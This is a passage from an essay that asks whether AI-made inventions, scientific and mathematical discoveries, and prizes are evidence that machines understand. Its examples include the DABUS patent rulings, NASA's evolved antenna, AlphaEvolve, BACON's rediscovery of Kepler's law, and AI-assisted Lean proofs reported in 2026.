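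Blind preferences like these are good evidence about the writing. They show that a certain kind of reader, given short passages, finds the machine's work at least as good as the alternative, and isn't just reacting to a label. The prediction that machine prose would always be recognisably bad has failed, at least at this length.

These results are much weaker evidence that the machine understands what it writes. If Porter and Machery are right about why their readers liked the machine's poems, a system could win readers' preference by writing plain, regular poems, whether or not it understood anything about grief or love. The second study is similarly ambiguous. Further training on an author's books may have taught ChatGPT how her sentences achieve their effects, or only her habits of vocabulary and rhythm, and a reader can hardly tell which from 450 finished words. The reader would learn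 more by asking for the same scene with the narrator's sister alive instead of dead, and checking whether the jokes, the silences and the empty chair changed too.

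## Inventions

Readers can disagree about a sonnet, but a test can settle whether a valve leaks. This gives inventions a clear advantage over poems as markers of understanding, and may be part of the appeal of the "kinder challenge" to produce a patentable invention. But a working valve doesn't show how anybody arrived at the design, and inventing involves several jobs: choosing a problem, finding a design that solves it, and recognising that the design works, and ideally why.

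An invention's problem and its solution sometimes come from different people. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at 3M, made an adhesive that stuck lightly and peeled off, and he spent years looking for a use for it. His colleague Art Fry found one because his paper bookmarks kept falling out of his hymn book, and the result was the Post-it note. If a machine had mixed the adhesive and Fry had done the rest, the Post-it note would be poor evidence that the machine understood bookmarks. Whether it understood adhesives would depend partly on whether it had noticed that this one was unusual.

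### Conception in patent law

American courts have had to decide which of these jobs makes somebody an inventor. *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), a chapter of the United States Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, collects the main cases. The courts chose conception, which a court in 1929 called "the complete performance of the mental part of the inventive act". To conceive an invention, a person must form a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The rest is reduction to practice, which means building the invention and testing it, or filing an application that describes it. Somebody else can do the building on the inventor's behalf.

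Hoping that an invention will work does not count as conceiving it. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter*, an inventor hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size but had no reasonable expectation that it would, and the court found no conception. Knowing only what a thing does is not enough either. For example, a researcher who can describe a gene by its main biological effect, but cannot envision its detailed make-up or say how to obtain it, has not conceived of the gene.

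Conception also requires the inventor to recognise the invention at the time. In *Langer v. Kaufman*, a new form of catalyst was produced before anyone noticed that it was new, and the court refused to backdate conception to when it was produced. Under *Silvestri v. Grant*, making something by accident without recognising what it is does not defeat the patent of the person who later recognises it first. Suppose a laboratory robot produces a new catalyst and logs it as a failed batch, and a year later a chemist reads the log and realises what the batch was. Under this doctrine, nobody had conceived of the catalyst until the chemist recognised it.

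Many of these cases come from disputes over who invented something first. Such disputes matter much less for applications filed since March 2013, when the United States began to favour the first inventor to file, but conception still determines who counts as an inventor.

To conceive an invention in the legal sense, an inventor must know in detail what it is but need not know exactly why it works. The court in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr*, a case about the AIDS drug AZT, held that inventors need not know that their invention will work. Another court held that an inventor "need not understand precisely why his invention works". So someone could conceive a device down to its last component without being able to say what would happen if one component were different, and would then lack understanding in the working sense. Conception is closer to having a complete, accurate blueprint in mind and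 knowing what it is a blueprint of.

### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, a physicist and computer scientist, set out to establish that a machine could be an inventor. He applied for patents around the world on two devices that he said his AI system DABUS had invented: a food container with a fractal surface and a flashing light for attracting attention in emergencies. The American court that heard his case expands the name as Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science, while R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* gives the last word as "Sentience". Thaler insisted that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either device.

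In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an AI system cannot be an inventor under the Patent Act. Judge Stark wrote that the court did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention, because the Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and in American statutes that word ordinarily means a human being. The Act also requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the inventor, but the judges expressly declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs. They cited earlier decisions that corporations and sovereign states cannot be inventors either.

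In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, which DABUS is not. Lord Kitchin noted that nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the two devices, because the patent office had no power to question Thaler's account and the courts had assumed it was true. He added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool".

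Thaler has had little more success elsewhere. South Africa granted a patent, but without substantive examination, R&D World reports. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted wording that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS, a description he disputes. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in March 2026, according to The Japan News' *AI Can't Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications* (2026).

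The US patent office (USPTO) has changed its approach to people who invent with the help of AI. Its guidance from February 2024 applied a test for joint inventors that measures how significant each person's contribution was. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew the earlier guidance in November 2025. The office reasoned that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor, which means that a person working alone with AI only has to meet the ordinary standard of conception. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, though it concedes that they may "generate ideas". The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration rather than a change in the law. The revised guidance was still in force when the law firm Crowell & Moring published its guide *AI And Inventorship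 In The U.S.* (2026).

The DABUS dispute concerns who may legally be an inventor, not whether machines understand. The rule that excludes DABUS would also exclude a machine that understood containers better than any living engineer, just as it excludes a company full of engineers. A win for Thaler would not have proved much either, because the courts accepted his account of what DABUS had done. The patent office came close to a claim about minds when it refused his application on the ground that conception is a mental act, but the Federal Circuit reached the same result from the word "individual" alone.

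If the easier challenge requires the machine's own name on the application, the rulings prevent any machine from meeting it in the United States or Britain, so failing it there is not evidence about what a machine understands. If a person may sign instead, a computer program met the challenge in 2005.

### Evolutionary search

That program used evolutionary search, a method that improves designs by repeated variation and selection. NASA used the same method for an antenna that flew in 2006 on the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. It looks like a bent paper clip, and it is hard to imagine an engineer drawing it. Hornby, Globus, Linden and Lohn describe the work in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2006). In outline, the search went like this:

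1. The engineers wrote down what the antenna had to do, including the directions in which it had to send a strong signal, and a formula for turning a design's performance into a score.
2. The program generated a population of random designs. Each was a short list of instructions for shaping a wire, such as going forward a certain distance or turning through a certain angle.
3. A simulator calculated how each antenna would behave, and the formula gave it a score.
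4. The program favoured the designs with better scores as parents of the next generation.
5. It produced new designs by altering the parents' instructions at random or by exchanging parts between two parents.
6. It sent the new designs back to the simulator and repeated the cycle until the scores were good enough.

The program behind the patent designed controllers, devices that hold something at a chosen value, as cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed. Martin Keane, John Koza and Matthew Streeter used genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search developed largely by Koza, in which the candidates are formulas or block diagrams. They decided which components the diagrams could contain. The computer then simulated each candidate and scored it on criteria such as how quickly and smoothly it brought the system to the chosen value. In January 2005 the patent office granted a patent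 on the resulting controllers, with the three men as the inventors.

In both projects, people set the problem and wrote the formula that scored the designs. Few of them would say that the search understood antennas or controllers, and with good reason. The program altered its designs without regard to what the alterations would do. It kept a bend in the wire because the bend raised the score, and it would have straightened the wire if the engineers had reversed the sign of the formula. The program also did not recognise what it had made, in the sense that patent law requires. It had a score for each design, but it was the engineers who knew that the best-scoring design was an antenna for a satellite.

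The simulator complicates this a little, because it can calculate what would happen if one arm of the antenna were longer, and the working definition of understanding is about answering questions of that sort. Someone with a model-based account could argue that the simulator, like the program EQUATION in the example of falling objects, contains the relevant dependence. But people built that knowledge into the simulator, and it could have calculated the behaviour of a useless antenna equally well. Anyone who thinks the simulator understands should have thought so before the search began, so the invention is not further evidence of understanding.

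NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit after the team had evolved an antenna with four identical arms. The new orbit required some signal straight up, and the engineers saw that the four-armed antenna's symmetry meant it would send almost no signal in that direction. They therefore set the program to search for an antenna with a single arm, rewrote the score, and had a new design within about a month. The search found both antennas, but only the engineers understood why the first one would fail in the new orbit.

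The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of success "competence without comprehension", and his main example is natural selection. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009) he quotes an indignant Victorian critic who summed up Darwin's theory as the view that, to make a perfect and beautiful machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thinks this summary is accurate. Random variation and differences in survival produced the eye without anything knowing what a lens was for. There are reasons for a lens's shape, but biologists were the first to state them. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) Dennett compares a termite mound with a church it strikingly resembles, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings and arguments for his towers, whereas no termite has any idea of the mound as a whole.

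A sceptic who asks for an invention has to accept that blind processes can invent. But Dennett's point does not support the stronger conclusion that machines can never understand. He thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, including in people. A system whose parts understand nothing might therefore still understand as a whole.

The antenna is also a limited counterexample, because evolutionary search needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly, thousands of times over. This is possible for an antenna because the physics is well known. Nobody could have written such a score for the Post-it note, whose value became clear only after people in offices had used it. An invention reached after a handful of trials, on a problem without a ready-made score, would be much harder to explain as the product of a blind search.

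### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces random variation with changes written by a large language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of computer programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. The model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results.

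*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to engineering. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and TPUs are Google's chips for machine learning. A human programmer first provides initial code, an evaluator and instructions based on expert advice. AlphaEvolve prompts the language model with earlier programs from its store, and the model writes modifications. The system compiles the modified code, runs it through the evaluator and stores only correct programs that rank highly. The selection rules also preserve some variety, so that the search does not narrow to one approach too early.

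| Job | Evolved antenna | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the problem | Engineers | Users |
| Starting point | Random designs | A simple program, usually from the user |
| Varying the designs | Random changes | A language model |
| Scoring | A simulator and the engineers' formula | An evaluator, usually from the user |
| Selecting | A fixed rule | A fixed rule |

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which followed experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that setting the problem took them many months, as they had to discover the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system towards valid solutions. Much of what they wanted became clear to them only as results came in. So even when a language model writes every line of the winning program, people may have done much of the inventing by designing the evaluator.

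The model's modifications are still very different from random ones. It has learned from a vast amount of code, so it tends to make modifications that a programmer might try. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, who introduced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), report that it needs thousands of samples from its language models, where FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, needed millions. They also found that results got worse when they left background information out of the prompts or used only a smaller model. Neither change should have mattered if the model had only been a source of random variation.

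How strongly a successful design indicates understanding depends on how many attempts the system had. Suppose a system that understands the problem has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the winning design on each attempt, and one that guesses blindly has a 1 in 100,000 chance. After 300,000 attempts, the first is almost certain to have succeeded, but the second has a 0.95 probability of having succeeded too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.05, so the design is almost no evidence of understanding. After only 100 attempts, the probabilities are 0.63 and 0.001, and the ratio is over 600.

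Learned tricks are now a more plausible rival explanation than blind search. A language model might have picked up many tricks for speeding up code, and apply them because they often appear in similar programs, without tracking why they help in this one. If such a model had a 1 in 200 chance of success with each attempt, it would succeed within 100 attempts with probability 0.39, and the ratio would drop to about 1.6. AlphaEvolve's success in so few attempts is therefore strong evidence against blind luck but only modest evidence of understanding. Success on problems where the usual tricks fail would be stronger evidence.

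Nobody knows the real figures, and the model's contribution is hard to separate from that of the loop around it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and its experiments include language models that anyone can download. This suggests that the best results don't depend on anything unique to Google's models, though the two systems were not run under matched conditions. The loop can make up for a weaker proposer because the evaluator discards its mistakes. For the same reason, the finished program doesn't show how many foolish proposals came before it, so the rejected ones would be worth reading.

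### Explaining and adapting the design

One way to find out whether an inventor understands a device is to ask her about it. Similarly, the patent office says that whether an inventor has conceived an invention depends on whether she can describe it "with particularity". Such a description shows that she knows what the invention is. To find out whether she also understands it, one would have to ask what would happen if a part were missing, or how she would change the design for a new purpose.

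NASA's change of orbit was a test of this sort. An evolved antenna with four arms passed every check that the first mission required, and it would also have passed if an engineer who understood it had designed it. The difference in understanding appeared only when the requirements changed. If a language model had designed the antenna, its answer to "Will this still do if we need a signal straight up?" would be better evidence of understanding than the antenna itself, provided it had to answer before anyone ran the simulator. A model that said no, gave the symmetry as its reason and proposed a single arm would have done what the engineers did.

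One objection is that human inventors often fail such questions too. Charles Goodyear found in 1839 that heating rubber with sulphur stops it from melting in summer and cracking in winter, but he didn't understand the chemistry. He could still have answered many questions about what would happen with less sulphur or more heat, because he had run many failed experiments. He understood part of the process, and his answers would have shown which part. An inventor who couldn't predict the effect of any change would seem much more like someone who had been lucky.

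The invention is still useful for testing understanding, even though a technician who invented nothing could explain the antenna equally well. A language model may have been trained on the answers to most questions about familiar devices, as it has been on Turing's questions about the summer's day. If the device is new, nobody has published what happens when one of its arms is bent, and an engineer can bend the arm and check whether the model's answer was right.

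## Scientific and mathematical discoveries

A scientific discovery looks closer to understanding than an invention does, because a scientist usually wants to know why something happens, while an inventor needs a device that works. Sam Altman relied on this difference when he asked David Deutsch whether GPT-8 would be a general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and told the story behind the solution. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

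### Choosing a problem and criticising guesses

Deutsch's reasons come from his view of science, which owes a great deal to the philosopher Karl Popper. He thinks scientists start with a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test their guesses, rather than extracting theories from data. The Decoder quotes him comparing this process to human thinking in general. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and a different tilt would produce different seasons. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone goes down to the underworld would explain winter equally well with another goddess and another journey.

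On this view, a correct theory of quantum gravity would not show who had done the thinking. If physicists had chosen the problem and written a formula for scoring the answers, the theory might have come from a search like the one that designed NASA's antenna. The model's story would be evidence that it had done both itself, provided the story was true and not simply composed afterwards.

Criticising guesses matters more to understanding than choosing the problem does. A student can fully understand a problem that her teacher chose. But to criticise a guess, she has to work out what else would be true if it were right, which requires grasping how things depend on one another.

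Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that physicists could mark more easily because they already know the answer. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him. He proposed the test in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis also thinks a new Einstein would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures, not just solve somebody else's.

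A present-day model has learned from many explanations of general relativity and could repeat them without understanding the theory. A model trained only on text that predates the theory would have no explanations to repeat, so arriving at the theory would be stronger evidence that it understands.

Success could also have other explanations. An examiner who asks for a new theory of gravity has already chosen the problem and revealed that it has a solution. If the model prints a thousand theories and a physicist who knows Einstein's equations picks out the right one, the physicist has done part of the work. The model would also have a good deal of material from before the cutoff. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite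 fit Newton's theory. Failure would be hard to interpret too, because far less text survives from that period than language models normally learn from.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

The question of how much the examiners have already done arose decades ago over a program called BACON, which looks for laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley began it in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and two colleagues, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. As they describe in *Scientific Discovery* (1987), it recovered Kepler's third law, which connects a planet's distance from the Sun (D) with the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). Its main rules were simple:

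1. If a quantity has the same value in every case, report a law.
2. If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
3. If one quantity rises as another falls, calculate their product.

The table applies these rules to modern figures, with distances in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
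| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet to within about 0.3%. The constant is 1 only because the units are the Earth's distance from the Sun and the Earth's year. Real measurements always vary a little, so the programmers had to decide how much variation BACON should ignore.

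David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that people had done the hard part before the program started. BACON received only the two columns of numbers it needed, whereas Kepler had to pick out those quantities from a mass of observations and theories, including his own idea that the five regular solids fix the spacing of the planets. If the table had also listed each planet's brightness, colour and number of moons, BACON would have had many more combinations to try with its three rules.

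An experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon, published in 1990, gives this objection some support. They gave 14 people the same two columns without saying what the numbers measured, and four found Kepler's law. Once somebody has chosen the variables, a person can find the law without knowing that the numbers concern planets. But choosing the variables can't have been Kepler's only difficulty, because he was already comparing distances with periods in his first book, in 1596, and didn't find the law until 1618.

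BACON's defenders can reply that it was meant to model only one part of discovery, finding a law in data already gathered. Simon thought that programs could take on the other parts too, because choosing what to measure is also a problem that can be solved by search. He and Deepak Kulkarni later built KEKADA, which proposed experiments and followed up surprising results as it retraced Hans Krebs's route to the urea cycle. This reply defends the research programme well, but it doesn't make BACON's own success better evidence of understanding.

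BACON would not have understood the orbits even if it had chosen the columns itself. Newton later explained Kepler's law by gravity, and his explanation shows that the constant D³/P² depends on the Sun's mass. If the Sun were twice as massive, the constant would double, and the Earth at its present distance would orbit it in about 258 days. BACON could not have worked this out from its table. Kepler could not have calculated it either, though he did look for a force from the Sun that moved the planets.

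### Mathematics in 2026

A model's training text cannot contain a proof that nobody has found. The research organisation Epoch AI used this fact in a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, described in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. Epoch gave models the problem statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, along with an offline collection of papers and a budget of $300 per problem. A model had to produce a proof or disproof that passed the Lean check.

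A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra brought its total to five. It disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and proved another in all four, which would be unlikely if it had just been lucky once. As of its 1 September announcement, Epoch was still waiting for mathematicians to explain what the solutions contained.

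A problem can be unsolved even though the main ideas for solving it are already in print. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by Astra. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Human mathematicians build on other people's ideas all the time, so this doesn't show that Astra understood nothing, but some of the credit for the insight belongs to the people whose ideas it used.

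OpenAI claims that its next model, which it has not released, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 communicating copies of the model found a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The copies took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to translate the proof into Lean.

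People guided much of the work. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems when a related question was solved, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful insights between groups. The general strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to stack an endless series of well-behaved flows so that together they blow up. Their method had needed a force that was not smooth. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, the remaining hurdle was to make the force smooth, and the agents seem to have done this.

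Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on related equations with AI help. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts, and the company denies that it did, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would not rush its review.

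The Lean check gives good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason to believe the 166-page paper that explains it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example of this problem. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it, but the user's own proof was still wrong.

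Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. In one place the code proves a weaker estimate than the paper states, and in another it proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Altman's test requires both a solution and an account of it, and people still have to check the account because the computer checked only the solution.

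On 6 October OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts, on 372 problems, by an internal model. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, and it revised fourteen others. Mathematicians are still checking the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, of which the company says there are thousands. Those failures would help show how often the model succeeds, which readers need to know before treating the successes as evidence.

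Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model was posing its own problems. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to do what Deutsch and Hassabis care about most. But it is much harder to pose a question worth answering than one that nobody has answered. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

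### Enzymes and machine-learning research

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and a discovery in biology often grows out of years of unpublished work. On 23 September, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A training cutoff could not have prevented this dispute over credit, because users can give a model findings that are not in its training text. How much we can infer about Claude from the discovery depends on how far the group had already got.

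Peter Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished work more deliberately in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected the agents' two results. A further run on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

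Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the contrast with mathematics is suggestive. An Erdős problem defines exactly what counts as success, and Lean rejects every invalid proof. Someone investigating an open-ended question has to decide what result would answer it and notice when an experiment falls short. The agents appear to have been much weaker at this than at writing code.

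### Whether a proof shows understanding

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers thin out. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Alpöge had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

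Until recently, somebody had to follow a proof to check it, so a community that accepted a proof usually included people who understood it. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that proof and understanding "are now clearly two quite different things". James Maynard of Oxford was almost certain that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists who accepted another OpenAI proof, about the foundations of particle physics, "do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147 written pages.

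These remarks are about what people understand, so they don't show that Claude understands as little of its proof as they do. Other mathematicians are more impressed by what the machine did. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) calls the proof the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of human thinking. Steven Strogatz of Cornell gives more of the credit to Alpöge, whom he compares to a skilful jockey on "a really fast horse", in a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

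In March, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they are fairly sure that solving them will take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, as quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If so, a system could hardly succeed by applying familiar tricks, and such a proof might be evidence of understanding. But Alpöge now says that the hypothesis "should be easy", and he expects most of his argument to prove unnecessary. Tao's expectation may turn out to be wrong, as Hofstadter's was about Chopin, and nobody can tell until people have worked out which ideas in the proof are new.

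Philosophers disagree about what it means to understand a proof. According to Boston Review, one proposal is that it means reconstructing the proof's "underlying plan", and another is that it means having the abilities that let someone reason successfully. The new proofs are fairly good evidence of understanding in the second sense. Lean can reject bad steps, but a system still has to propose good ones, and blind guessing would not find a long proof in the lifetime of the universe. Astra's repeated success on the same Erdős problems also suggests an ability, at least within a narrow range.

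There is much less evidence that Claude grasped the plan. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that Alpöge says his code "is full of garbage" and that one team has cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000. Someone who saw how the whole argument fit together could presumably have left out much of what the team cut. This isn't conclusive, because people's first proofs are often clumsy too, and Alpöge was in a hurry and could have asked Claude to tidy up. Tao wants mathematicians to put more effort into what he calls proof digestion, which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*). A model that could do this for its own proof would show more understanding than one that had only found the proof.

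A verified proof is good evidence that its author can reason about the subject, and weaker evidence that it knows why the theorem is true. Mathematicians often test whether someone knows why by changing an assumption. For example, OpenAI's proof about fluids allows an outside force, and someone who understood it should be able to say which steps fail without that force. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper on 20 November that claims a blowup with no outside force, but they have not yet released a data file that others need to check it. Researchers could still ask a model trained before that date what would have to change in the original construction to remove the force, because the model would not have seen their answer.

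## Prizes and competitions

Few people can check a long proof about fluids, so most people who read that a machine has found one must rely on someone else's judgment. A prize is a convenient way to learn that judgment, because experts usually award it and the result is public.

A prize can certify that a work is good, that the judges believe a particular person or machine made it, or that somebody deserves credit for it. When people compete against people, a prize usually certifies all three. In 2024, the photographer Miles Astray showed that they can be separated by entering a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of a photography competition, the 1839 Awards. The bird appeared headless because it was bending round to scratch its belly. The jury gave the picture third place and the public voted it their favourite. The organisers disqualified it after Astray revealed that he had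 taken it with a camera. The judges' mistake about who made the picture gave them no reason to change their minds about its quality.

One argument against relying on prizes is that they are only second-hand evidence. Suppose the judges see the finished work, W, and nothing else. Then, with U standing for "the system understands" as before,

P(prize | W, U) = P(prize | W, not U)

For anyone who already knows how good the work is, such as a mathematician who can judge a proof herself, the prize has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it adds no evidence that the machine understands.

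But most people can't judge the proof, and those who can may want a particular answer. A company selling a model would like its results to be historic, and a critic who has long called such models shallow would like them to be trivial. Independent judges who set their criteria in advance guard against both biases, but they mainly protect against mistakes about the quality of the results. A judge who confirms that a proof is correct has usually not asked whether its author understands it.

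### Chatbots, pictures and novels

The American businessman Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, in which judges exchanged typed messages with hidden people and programs and tried to tell them apart. Each year, the program they found most like a person won a bronze medal. ALICE, a chatbot by Richard Wallace, won in 2000, 2001 and 2004.

ALICE worked by matching patterns. Under a typical rule, such a program might reply "Tell me more about your family" to any message that begins "My mother", whether the message says that she is a dentist or that she has just died. Even casual users often caught ALICE out within a short conversation. Its medals showed that it was better than the other programs entered in those years, but all of them could have been poor, since a prize for the best entry is awarded whatever the standard.

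People who used machines have won art and fiction prizes. In 2022 Jason Allen won first prize in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney. Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards in 2023 with an AI-generated portrait, but refused the award. The novelist Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, in January 2024, and said that about 5% of her book quoted ChatGPT word for word. She later explained that the quoted passages were the replies of a chatbot in the story. Her prize is hardly evidence about ChatGPT, since a good novelist can make use of a dull answer.

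Allen's picture shows how human selection weakens a prize as evidence of machine understanding. He said he gave Midjourney at least 624 prompts, and he edited the result in other software. He also recognised which picture was worth developing, so much of the judgement that the prize rewarded was his.

Selection also happens when nobody intends it. Suppose 1,000 people each enter a machine-written story in a different contest, and a program without understanding has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning each one. The chance that at least one story wins is 63%, and newspapers will report that win. If a program that understood stories had a 1 in 50 chance each time, a win by one story chosen in advance would support understanding with a likelihood ratio of 20, but the news that at least one of the thousand had won would support it with a ratio of only about 1.6. In their study of readers who weren't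 told who wrote each poem, Porter and Machery avoided this problem by using the first poems that ChatGPT produced.

### Nobel-level science

Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist at Sony, proposed building an AI system that makes major biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize in *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (Kitano, 2016). He developed the plan in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021). According to Sony AI's *Dr. Hiroaki Kitano's Vision Behind a New Grand Challenge* (2021), the system should be highly autonomous and do science indistinguishable in quality from that of the best human scientists.

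If the challenge is used as a test of understanding, the system's autonomy matters more than the prize. When no scientist chooses the problem or selects the promising results, there is less human understanding to explain the success. But Kitano also suggested in 2016 that such systems might work through all possible hypotheses, which people cannot do. A system that tries every hypothesis and keeps those that pass the experiments could make a great discovery much as NASA's program found its antenna. This is no objection to Kitano's plan, because he proposed the challenge to speed up science and not to test understanding.

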